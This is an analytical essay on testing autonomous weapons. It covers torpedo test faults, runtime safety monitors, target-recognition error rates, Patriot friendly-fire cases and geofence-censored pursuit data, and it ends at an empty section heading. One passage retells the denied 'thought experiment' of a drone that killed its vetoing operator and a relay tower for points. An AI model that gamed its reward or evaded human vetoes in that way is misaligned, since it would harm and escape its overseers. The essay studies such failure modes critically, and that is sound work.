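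Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy could not afford to lose any in training, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. Crews therefore fitted a water-filled exercise head that emptied at the end of the run, so the torpedo floated and could be recovered. They also set the torpedo to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* says that the Navy ran no pre-war tests of production torpedoes against an actual target, and that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor. But a recollection published by the Destroyer History Foundation says that testers did check the magnetic exploder as the torpedo passed a simulated steel hull. Either way, these runs never showed the exploder setting off a warhead.

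Live firings were very rare. On 26 May 1926, the Navy fired two torpedoes with forerunners of the magnetic exploder at the hulk of an old submarine, according to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*. One broke the hulk in two, and the other passed underneath without exploding.

When submarine captains reported torpedo failures in the war, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance first blamed the captains, because the torpedoes had worked in pre-war tests. It later accepted that the torpedoes ran about four feet too deep. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the Bureau thought this was because its staff had calibrated them with test heads lighter than the warhead. The real warhead made the torpedo heavier overall and heavier in the nose, so it ran deeper.

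On 20 June 1942, submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through fishnets to measure how deep they ran. The holes suggested an error of about eleven feet. If the lighter exercise head accounted for four of those feet, about seven had another cause. According to Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020), the Bureau eventually conceded a design problem in the depth mechanism. The Destroyer History Foundation's account says the Navy's depth recorder went inside the exercise head. Unlike a fishnet, it therefore couldn't measure the depth of a torpedo carrying a real warhead.

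The other two faults had nothing to do with the head's weight. The magnetic exploder was too sensitive, and if a camera did take the sensor's place, the inert tests could not have shown this. The contact exploder failed because the Mark 14 was faster than earlier torpedoes and hit hard enough to bend the parts around the firing pin. Hackaday says the designers seem to have noticed the problem early and fitted stronger springs, but the torpedo's top speed then rose further and nobody tested the exploder again. Tests with exercise heads did not reveal the fault because the torpedoes never hit anything. Firing one into a steel plate would probably have exposed it, even without explosive.

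Commander Daspit, a submarine captain, provided one of the clearest demonstrations. He had stopped a ship but could not sink it, so he fired nine more torpedoes from close range and at right angles to the hull. All nine hit and none exploded, according to Ahoy - Mac's Web Log, and he took his last torpedo home.

The faults also made one another harder to detect. The Naval Submarine League, an association for submariners, argues that the magnetic exploder's failure masked both the deep running and the duds. If a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding, the crew could not tell whether it had run too deep or its exploder had failed. Zimmerman (2013) quotes the historian Clay Blair, who wrote that isolating all three defects took 21 months of war.

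The Navy used water-filled heads in its Mark 14 tests mainly to save money rather than for safety, and it might have found all three faults if it had paid for more live firings. But an autonomous weapon with an inert round goes through much the same kind of test. As with the torpedo, some of its faults may come from the test equipment, while others are ordinary design faults that the equipment hides. Correcting the weight of the Mark 14's test head would have fixed about four feet of the depth error but would not have fixed the exploders.

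### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor can change a weapon more than a water-filled head does, because it can override the weapon's decisions. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built one called the Watchdog for a Pentagon-funded project on testing autonomous vehicles safely.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes an onboard Watchdog that enforces safety limits on a drone during a test flight. Before the flight, the test manager sets the limits, such as areas the drone must avoid, a minimum distance from other vehicles and a maximum bank angle. Each limit comes with a remedy, for example circling in place. If the drone breaks a limit, the Watchdog overrides the autonomy software by sending its own commands to the autopilot, which steers the aircraft.

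The Watchdog also reports to the safety staff by radio. If they send an emergency stop, the order goes ahead of all other traffic and waits for at most one message already being sent. The Watchdog keeps working if the radio fails, because it can act without the ground station.

At the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland, the team flew a small drone through scenarios meant to make it break the limits. In one, the drone kept its distance from real vehicles while interacting with a simulated one. Scheidt and colleagues report that the Watchdog could prevent unsafe actions, and they call the result "guaranteed safe testing". Small-drone flights by the people who built the monitor are limited evidence for a guarantee, especially as they give no failure rate.

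A safety monitor adds hardware, and therefore weight, to the weapon being tested. Scheidt's (2016) patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes a monitor with its own navigation equipment, radio and processor, so that it can work when the vehicle's systems fail. On a large aircraft the extra weight hardly matters, but on a munition that a soldier carries in a backpack it could affect how the weapon flies.

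The Johns Hopkins system also includes a Stimulator, which sends modelled sensor data to the autonomy software to make it react to vehicles that aren't there. This allows safe tests of complicated encounters, but the drone's real sensors play no part in detecting those vehicles.

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends runtime monitoring because it makes testing safer and faster, records useful data, and lets the team recover the vehicle and try again after a problem. But the guidebook also notes that a monitor makes the system more complex, uses computing power that the weapon may need, and requires its own verification.

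Defining what counts as safe is difficult too. A drone's safe height, for instance, depends on its speed, bank angle, weight and the wind, and the monitor has to check these together in real time. A fixed limit avoids that calculation, but it has to be set cautiously, so it will stop some maneuvers that would have ended safely.

The effect of the monitor's computing load can be hard to judge. Suppose a target recognizer processes an image every 40 milliseconds by itself and every 50 when it shares a processor with the monitor. At 40 metres a second, the drone then travels 2 metres between images instead of 1.6, which probably makes little difference to its aim. But two programs might interfere with each other only when the recognizer runs at full speed. Every test with the monitor would miss this fault, which would appear once someone removed the monitor. A difference of 10 milliseconds could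 matter, because WIRE's false command lasted only 14.

### Removing the monitor or keeping it

If the team removes the monitor before fielding the weapon, the system it fields will differ from the one it tested. The fielded weapon is lighter, its software runs at a different speed, and nothing will stop the mistakes that the monitor used to catch. The team can still use the test results, but it has to count every action the monitor stopped as one the fielded weapon would have completed.

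If the monitor stays in the weapon, its weight and computing load are the same in the test and in the field. Its interventions are also part of the weapon's normal behavior, so a safety argument could rely on them. This seems the better choice when the weapon can carry the extra hardware. However, the monitor's limits will change between the range and the battlefield. A limit on bank angle that protected the drone in testing might prevent it from dodging gunfire, and an enemy might feed the monitor false navigation signals to make the drone break off an attack. Testers therefore have to try the monitor with its wartime settings, including what happens when it intervenes wrongly or fails.

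Supporters of monitors can also say that the distortion is worth it. Suppose the range safety officer allows twenty gentle flights far from any boundary without a monitor. With one, she allows two hundred, many of them low, fast and close to other vehicles, and the monitor takes over in nine. The log of each takeover shows what the autonomy software was commanding the drone to do just beforehand. The team would probably learn more about the drone's faults from those nine logs than from twenty uneventful flights.

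This is a good argument, provided that the team counts the nine takeovers as failures of the autonomy rather than as range incidents. The logs also have gaps, because a takeover at a geofence cuts the chase short and a record of what a drone did may not show why it did it. In 2015, Scheidt and colleagues still described finding the reasons behind an autonomous decision as a significant challenge.

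Monitors also help much less with misidentification. If a drone attacks a bus instead of a tank and both are inside the cleared square, it breaks no limit on height, speed or distance. To catch that mistake, the monitor would have to tell buses from tanks, which would make it about as hard to check as the software it supervises.

### Exceptions for one loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a fictional one weighs 12 kilograms, including a 3-kilogram warhead mounted 40 centimetres ahead of its balance point. For testing, the team replaces the warhead with a 2.2-kilogram telemetry kit, which measures the flight and radios the data to the ground. The munition now weighs 11.2 kilograms, and its balance point moves back by

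$$\frac{0.8 \times 40}{11.2} \approx 2.9 \text{ cm}$$

which is enough to matter on a small airframe. The team's list of exceptions might look like this.

| Device | Change to the munition | Fault it could hide | Compensating test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry kit in place of the warhead | 0.8 kg lighter, balance point 2.9 cm further back | With a warhead, it is too nose-heavy to pull out of a dive after an abort order | Add ballast until weight and balance match, then repeat the aborted dives |
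| Disabled fuze | Nothing arms or fires | The fuze fails on impact or fires early | Dive into hard and soft targets with a real fuze and a small smoke charge, then fire some complete live rounds |
| Telemetry radio | Never out of contact with the ground | It behaves badly after losing every link | Turn the radio off, record data on board, and leave only the termination receiver listening |
| Monitor on the main processor | Processes an image every 50 milliseconds instead of 40 | Two programs interfere at full speed | Replay recorded flights on the production processor, with and without the monitor |
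| Monitor's 45-degree bank limit | Makes no steep turns | It stalls or loses its target in a steep turn | Raise the limit in steps, high above empty ground |
| Safety operator's consent switch | Watches the target for about four more seconds before diving | It commits to a target on the basis of one poor image | Record when the software first chose to dive, and score that choice |

Some of these tests are cheap, since ballast costs almost nothing and the replay needs no flying. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* advises managers to keep treating a critical fault as a risk if only analysis has ruled it out, because analysis covers only the factors that people know about. Under that advice, if an engineer skipped the flights with ballast and only calculated that the munition would pull out of its dive, managers should still treat a failure to pull out as a risk.

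Testing the fuze costs more, because a smoke charge doesn't reproduce everything about a warhead and each live round destroys a munition. A program short of money will be tempted to stop after two live rounds, as the Navy did in 1926.

Testing each exception separately can still miss a fault that appears only when two of the original conditions occur together, such as a steep turn with a full-weight warhead. Gill and colleagues describe a similar gap in the testing of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which failed to dock with the International Space Station in 2019. Boeing later acknowledged that it had tested the software in chunks instead of running the whole mission, from launch to docking, in one test. The munition team should therefore keep some rounds for complete flights with a live warhead, no telemetry radio, and no monitor unless the fielded version will carry one. The range safety officer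 would probably insist on flying these rounds over open sea and keeping the termination receiver.

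## Why can an empty range not show how often a weapon will misidentify targets?

A live test over open sea can show that a loitering munition arms, dives and explodes. But if range staff have cleared away every boat except the target, the test can't show how often the munition would attack a fishing boat instead of a patrol boat, because there is no fishing boat for it to misidentify.

### From sensor data to a decision

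A target recognizer is the software that identifies what a weapon's sensors detect. In the fictional drone from the range test, a heat-sensitive camera takes a picture of the ground, and one program marks patches that stand out from their surroundings. Another program, probably a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures, gives each patch a score between 0 and 1 for "tracked military vehicle". The drone follows a promising patch through several more pictures and averages the scores. If the average is above a threshold, say 0.8, the drone treats the object as a target.

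A score of 0.8 means roughly that the patch looks much more like the tanks in the training pictures than like the other things in them, not that 80 percent of objects with that score are tanks. Developers can adjust the scores to match real frequencies, but the match only holds when the mix of objects and the conditions are similar to those used for the adjustment.

A farm tractor with a hot engine might score 0.85, while a tank under a wet tarpaulin might score 0.4. Metal and ground cool at different speeds at dusk, so a hull can be as warm as the rocks around it for a while. Enemies build decoys to score highly. A friendly tank of the same model as the enemy's also scores highly, which is correct because the picture doesn't show who owns it.

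*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "brittleness" to describe how automated systems can work well in normal conditions and fail badly outside them. Scharre argues that keeping control of such a system depends partly on predicting how it will behave where people use it. Results from an empty range support predictions about other empty places.

Tests on an empty range can also mislead whoever sets the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold helps the drone find more of the surrogate tanks, and it causes no misidentifications because there is nothing else on the range to select. Even software that labelled every warm object a tank would get a perfect score there.

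### Ten tanks and ten thousand civilian vehicles

Suppose the recognizer selects 95 percent of the real targets it sees (its detection rate) and wrongly selects 0.1 percent of the other vehicles (its false alarm rate). On a range with ten targets and nothing else, it will find nine or ten of them and raise no false alarms, and it would raise none even if its false alarm rate were 50 percent.

Now the drone searches an area with 10 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. On average it makes

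$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \text{ correct selections and } 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10 \text{ wrong ones}$$

so about half of the objects it selects are civilian vehicles. The recognizer hasn't become any worse. There are just a thousand times as many chances to make one kind of mistake as there are to get a target right.

The usual version of this calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. The average of ten mistakes a day doesn't depend on that assumption, but how the mistakes are spread across days does. If the recognizer misidentifies one model of water tanker as a rocket launcher, it might make no mistakes for nine days and a hundred on the tenth, when a convoy of tankers arrives.

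Independence matters even more if the drone takes a second look before attacking. If errors on the two looks are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from 10 to 0.01, while correct selections fall only from 9.5 to about 9. But a water tanker that looks like a launcher will probably still look like one half a second later, and in the worst case the second look removes no false alarms. Testers need many different civilian vehicles to find out how much the second look reduces false alarms.

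A commander could reply that she would never send the drone into such a crowded area. In a stretch of desert with 20 civilian vehicles, the same recognizer would raise 0.02 false alarms on average, and nearly everything it selected would be a real target. This is a good reason to include the density of civilian traffic in the drone's operating envelope, the stated conditions under which it is approved for use. But that protects civilians only while traffic stays as light as she expects, and it may get heavier if people flee a town along the desert road.

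### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system operated under a similar imbalance. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computers classify them, and operators see the results as icons on a screen. An operator must authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

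The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine attacking ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties in thirty days. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

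Two aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, or one-twentieth of the fictional drone's rate. The rate per sortie is only a rough measure, since some aircraft passed no Patriot radar and others passed many. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had led the Army's study of the human side of the accidents.

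Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defense, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

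The inquiry summary, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), traces the wrong symbol to the software's criteria. Programmers had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, so the criteria were very broad. A Tornado starting its descent with no IFF reply met them. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

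The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better because it had the jet's data recorder and the witness statements. FlightGlobal reported that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks, so even a minute wasn't long. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

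On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier from central Iraq, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's account, summarized in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which also labelled the track a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each report made the other units more confident, and the headquarters ordered two missiles launched.

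Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second check before anything fired, but left the system in automatic mode. A false missile track then appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

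These accounts conflict on whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley's account explains how the operators mistook a jet for a missile, which Central Command's summary does not. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, also described tracks of missiles that didn't exist in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), though he was not an investigator. In Central Command's version, people at several sites took their agreement as confirmation. That would have been reasonable if the sites' errors had been independent, but the sites used the same kind of equipment and had heard one another's reports.

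| Kind of cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Over-broad missile criteria; an IFF fault on the jet that its crew didn't know about | A missile track where there was no missile |
| Procedure | IFF codes for a second, unencrypted mode not loaded; communications equipment still in transit; a flight route that ignored Patriot positions | In Central Command's version, sites that reinforced one another's mistake; in Hawley's, standby launchers combined with automatic mode |
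| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | In Hawley's version, an officer who didn't know or didn't remember what "ready" would do |

### What the earlier tests had shown

Clean tests had mostly revealed Patriot's faults before the war, so those faults give only limited support to the argument from missing conditions. According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests had shown that the automated logic misclassified tracks. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem, and the test findings never reached operators' training or tactics. The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

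Hawley writes that developers assumed operators would compensate for the system's known errors but never tested this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded the skills operators needed to track everything else in the sky. So the tests probably lacked a crew who had to question what their screen showed while the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

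After the war, the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix these problems. Hawley's team found that in that test, fratricides, or the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. A test can therefore reveal misidentification without killing anyone, as long as it includes friendly aircraft. But the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Planners had also rescripted parts of the test to work around the weaknesses of poorly trained crews, which made it less informative.

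The software fault might have been easier to fix earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, argues that accidents become more likely when operators can give feedback only in final testing, too late to change the basic design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, recommends that certification expose brittleness before the government awards a contract. Earlier feedback and earlier certification both seem sensible, although Patriot's managers did little despite years of warnings.

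### Recognition failures outside the range

In 2003, Patriot used human-written rules. Newer recognizers learn from data, and armed forces disclose little about how often these recognizers make mistakes. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) therefore looks at self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to American regulators.

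Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, sorted California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. She attributes 50 percent to possible false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind. Unexpected actions by other road users account for 33 percent, missed detections for 10 percent and planning mistakes for 7 percent. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the last two. The two larger categories emerged once the cars were on real roads.

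These false detections are only possible ones, because Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions, which also make up about 30 percent of crashes between human drivers. If self-driving cars would have been hit from behind that often anyway, only the other 20 percentage points need explaining, and some of those cars may have braked for something real, such as a cat.

A share of crashes is also not a false alarm rate, because it leaves out all the shadows that the cars correctly ignored. Car designers also have good reason to set a low threshold for braking, since braking for a shadow is usually better than hitting a child. A weapon's designers can instead have it hold fire when in doubt. The 50 percent figure is therefore almost no guide to how often a weapon would err. It is better evidence that, even after their own testing, the developers were unprepared for the most common failures.

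Cummings concludes that countries should build physical test ranges for AI and not rely on simulation alone. But her evidence comes from public streets, so it supports such ranges only if they are as cluttered as a street.

Recent friendly-fire cases are weaker evidence about recognizers. On 1 March 2026, three American F-15s were shot down over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) leaned towards blaming a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but no investigation had yet reported. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet fired the missiles. If so, the mistake was probably a pilot's. New Lines Magazine also reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

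People also misidentify targets, so the fair comparison for a recognizer is a trained person's error rate in the same crowded place. A test on an empty range measures neither error rate.

### Putting the clutter back

Testers have at least four ways to restore much of what range staff clear away, as long as nothing dangerous can leave the drone.

Armies already build mock villages to train soldiers for fighting in towns. A test team can fill one with tractors, buses and role-players and fly an unarmed drone over it. This tests the real sensor on real objects it could misidentify, and the team can arrange difficult scenes, such as a livestock truck beside a launcher in heavy rain. But a mock village lacks variety. With 40 civilian vehicles and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the team should expect 0.04 false alarms per pass. Twenty-five passes would raise the expected number to one, but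 all of them would be over the same 40 vehicles. If the weapon mistakes a certain kind of water tanker for a target and the village doesn't contain one, more passes won't reveal the error.

**Replaying recorded data** tests the recognizer on far more vehicles. The team records a busy road with the drone's own type of camera, then runs the recordings through the recognizer. It can repeat this overnight for every software update, which no live test could match. However, the recording fixes the viewpoint. If the new software would have turned the drone for a closer look, the team has no picture from that angle unless a simulation can supply a realistic one. Someone also has to label every vehicle correctly. If the labellers get one vehicle in a thousand wrong, their mistakes will be about as common as the false alarms the team is trying to count.

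In a **captive-carry test**, an aircraft carries the weapon's seeker, the part that finds and follows the target, but never releases the weapon. Testers can try the seeker on thousands of real vehicles or ships in real weather. If the Navy had flown such a test near the freighter Jagvivek in 1988, it might have seen the seeker lock onto the ship without killing anyone. But the aircraft turns away before the final dive, when the object fills the seeker's view and the seeker may switch targets. It also flies over the testers' own country, where trucks and farm machinery may look quite different from those where the weapon will be used.

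The most complete of the four is a **firing-disabled trial**. Ordinary users take the whole weapon on exercises or patrols. Its software does everything up to and including the command to fire, which it records, but a break in the firing circuit prevents the weapon from firing. This tests the crew, the radio links and the procedures along with the recognizer. A Patriot battery could track friendly aircraft for months and record how often it would have fired at them.

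In a trial with firing disabled, the crew know that nothing will launch, so they may approve a doubtful target more casually than they would in war. The trial also leaves out everything after the first shot, such as smoke, burning vehicles and people running. Turning firing back on is risky too. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, keeping the launchers on standby had worked much like disabling firing, and the order to take them off standby led to White's death.

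None of these methods includes an enemy who has studied the weapon. Suppose an enemy places 100 plywood decoys in the area with 10,000 civilian vehicles, and the recognizer has a 60 percent chance of mistaking each decoy for a target. The drone would then select an average of 60 decoys, 10 civilian vehicles and 9.5 real targets, so 88 percent of its selections would be wrong. Most of the wasted bombs would hit only decoys, but they could also hit houses if the enemy parked the decoys next to them.

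Testers can hire a team to play the enemy, give it a copy of the recognizer and pay it for every false alarm it causes. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and such surprises would improve tests too. But what the team finds in a month is only the minimum a real enemy could find, because a real enemy has more time, can examine wrecked drones and sees which disguises survive.

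The enemy can also make real targets look civilian. If it hides launchers under the bodies of school buses, the weapon will detect fewer launchers, and programmers will come under pressure to retrain the recognizer to catch the disguised ones. The retrained version will probably select more real school buses, and the false alarm rate that testers measured before the change will no longer apply.

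## Why can a geofenced test not show where a weapon would stop?

A weapon can select the right target and still cause harm by following it too far, which is why Directive 3000.09 limits engagements by time and area. A test team can easily see how a drone begins a chase but has more trouble seeing how the chase would end, because on a small range the geofence may stop the drone first.

### How pursuit works

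SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes how the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, searches for targets on its own. It flies by satellite navigation or along a stored route to an area where its users allow it to attack, then switches on a seeker that detects radar signals. Stored rules may rank the radars it finds. If it can't find the preferred radars, it is supposed to attack secondary targets. Most loitering munitions can't land, so they destroy themselves if they find nothing.

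A moving target requires more steps. The software keeps a track, a running estimate of the target's position and speed, and updates it with each new picture. When a truck drives behind a barn, the software predicts where it will come out and searches there, a step called reacquisition. If the truck doesn't appear, the weapon might widen the search, switch to another target or go back to circling. Manufacturers rarely publish these rules, but their advertisements give hints. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), a brochure for a smaller relative of the Harpy, lists automatic search for moving targets and "abort and re-attack". According to Army Recognition's *IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears with dual EO/IR and anti-radar seeker* (2025), the operator can continue the attack with a camera if the target radar shuts down.

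A pursuit can end without a hit if the weapon reaches a time limit or boundary set in its software, or if an operator supervising the attack aborts it. SIPRI says such an operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, then order the weapon to destroy itself, resume circling or, in some cases, fly home.

Even an "unbounded" pursuit ends when the weapon runs out of fuel, but a large weapon may be several countries away by then. SIPRI gives flight times over the target of ten minutes for the small American Switchblade and nine hours for the Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy. At 40 metres a second, the speed of the fictional drone in the range test, a weapon would travel 24 kilometres in ten minutes and nearly 1,300 kilometres in nine hours.

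### Faults that would lengthen a chase

A drone can leave its area while its own navigation shows it safely inside. If an enemy jams the satellite signals, the drone may have to work out its position by adding up the accelerations it measures. Suppose its sensor is wrong by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared and nothing corrects the error. After $t$ seconds, the position is wrong by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times t^2 \text{ metres}$$

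which is 72 metres after two minutes but 1.8 kilometres after ten. A chase that a fence ends after two minutes would make this sensor look quite good.

A moving target can also shift the search area. Suppose that whenever a drone loses a truck, it searches within 2 kilometres of where it last saw the truck, a limit the programmers chose to keep the search under control. If the drone finds the truck at the edge of this area five times in a row, always in the same direction, the search will have moved 10 kilometres. The programmers could prevent this by measuring the limit for every search from the fixed centre of the assigned area.

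If a drone loses its radio link, the operator's abort order can't reach it, so programmers have to decide in advance what the drone will do. "Continue if already tracking a target" is a tempting rule when the enemy jams radios. Scharre argues that the damage an autonomous system could do depends partly on how long a failure lasts before a person corrects it. Under this rule, a failure without a link could last until the drone runs out of fuel. The geofence keeps a test drone fairly close to its ground station, where the radio works well, so the test is unlikely to include a lost link unless the team causes one.

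Some faults depend on where the vehicle is. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes how six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in February 2007 lost their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications at the international date line. The software apparently couldn't handle the change of date. Test flights over a range in Nevada would not have exposed the fault, however many there were.

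The best-known example of a badly specified objective is a simulation that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that was rewarded for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed the operator who kept vetoing its attacks and, after losing points for that, destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and that Hamilton said he had misspoken about a "thought experiment" but still called the outcome plausible. PolitiFact quotes a correction saying that the idea came from outside the military, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* gives no further detail about its source.

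The story is therefore not evidence of how often drones would do this, or whether any would, but it does illustrate how a penalty can fail. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for destroying each of ten missile sites, and its operator vetoes four of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it earns 60 points. If it destroys the tower and then all ten sites, it earns 100, or 70 after a 30-point penalty for the tower. This matters only if developers train the drone to maximize points, allow it to attack its own side's tower, and give it enough information to connect the tower with the vetoes. Wood also points out that the drone in the story was under human control, since a person could veto its attacks. He argues that if a real test had revealed such behavior, developers should have fixed the problem rather than abandoned the project.

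An objective could lengthen a chase in the same way even if the drone never attacked an operator. If a drone gets 10 points for hitting a launcher and loses one for each kilometre it flies outside its area, it can fly up to 10 kilometres outside for a guaranteed hit without a net loss of points. Programmers who want the drone to stay inside should forbid it from leaving rather than deduct points when it does.

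### A thin public record

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an autonomous weapon pursuing targets without limit. The concern rests on reasoning about how the software works and on accidents that had other causes.

There have been few public opportunities to observe where an autonomous weapon would stop. In 2017 SIPRI could identify only four operational loitering munitions able to find, track and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli, though there are probably more now. Their fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defenses. When Azerbaijan used one of the four, the Harop, in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, an operator reportedly stayed in control. The United States, Germany and Britain had all cancelled similar weapons, partly because autonomous targeting was controversial.

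Secrecy also makes the record hard to interpret. A loitering munition that chases a truck too far usually destroys the best evidence when it explodes, and its owner has little reason to publish whatever evidence remains. The lack of known cases could mean that the limits work, that few armed forces have relied on them, or that nobody has disclosed the failures.

### What the fence cuts off

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the outcome occurs, so they know only that the outcome lies beyond some value. Every chase that a geofence stops is censored, because testers learn only that the weapon would have continued past the fence, not where it would have stopped.

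American operational testers already work with censored data. *Censored Data Analysis* (Lillard, 2013) gives an example of ten searches for a target. Seven succeeded, and three ended after about six hours without finding it. Scoring these as seven passes and three failures gives 82 percent confidence that the system finds its target at least half the time. Lillard instead uses the time each successful search took and records the others as "more than" the time at which they stopped, which raises that confidence to 93 percent.

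The improvement comes partly from assuming a shape for the curve, which lets an analyst estimate what happens after the cutoff. Lillard advises analysts to check that assumption. He also warns that with small samples and heavy censoring, the chance of wrongly concluding that a system meets its requirement is higher than the error rate they chose.

The assumption that every run would eventually end by itself is especially doubtful for pursuit. *Mine Neutralization Case Study* (McGinnity, 2014) describes a test of a helicopter-launched device that must find a sea mine again and destroy it. The time requirement was 15 minutes, and the testers stopped each run at 45. McGinnity assumes that the device would eventually detect the mine given unlimited time, which is reasonable for a mine moored to the seabed. The equivalent assumption for a drone is that every chase would eventually end by itself,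 but that is what the team is trying to find out.

Suppose the team runs 40 pursuits with a fence 5 kilometres from the start. The fence stops 6 of them, and the other 34 end on their own before reaching it. So 6 out of 40, or 15 percent, reach 5 kilometres. The share that would have gone past 20 kilometres depends on what those six drones would have done if the fence had not stopped them.

| What happens beyond the fence | Share of the 40 pursuits expected to pass 20 km |
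| --- | --- |
| All six would have ended within another kilometre | 0% |
| The share still going keeps falling to 15% of its value every 5 km | 0.05% |
| Half of the remaining pursuits end each time the distance doubles | 3.75% |
| The six had no working stopping rule, and enough fuel | 15% |

All four rows fit the test results, so based on the data alone, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 15 percent. More runs of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. If the team ran 4,000 pursuits and the fence stopped 600, the range would still be 0 to 15 percent.

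The 34 completed runs may also be less informative than they look. Suppose the drone hit the truck within a kilometre in 25 of them, and the truck reached the end of the range road and stopped in another five. Only the remaining four show the drone giving up. The fence therefore ended six of the ten pursuits in which the target kept getting away. The team should record why each chase ended as well as where.

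### When a fallback hides the result

Other safety measures can end a test early. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs in the first flight test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force program for bombs that share information and divide up targets. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the bombs contacted each other and detected a GPS jammer. Rules preloaded by a mission planner did not make the jammer the top priority, so the bombs identified two more important targets. But because of an improper software load, the guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation system, and both bombs hit a preset fail-safe location instead.

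The bombs did not pursue any targets, and AFRL classed them as semi-autonomous because they could choose only from an approved list of behaviors. The test showed that the fallback worked, but because the bombs used it, the test could not show whether they could have steered to the targets they had picked. An AFRL director called the demonstration successful, while The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* called it "not a complete success".

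The team got the missing result by fixing the fault and flying again. AFRL (2021) says engineers checked the new software in a simulation connected to real weapon hardware, and on 19 February four bombs struck several targets. AFRL (2021) also reports that in May a ground station sent a new target to bombs already in flight. Repeating the test worked because the fallback took over only when something went wrong, whereas a geofence stops every long chase at the same place, however many times the team repeats it.

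### Getting some of the information back

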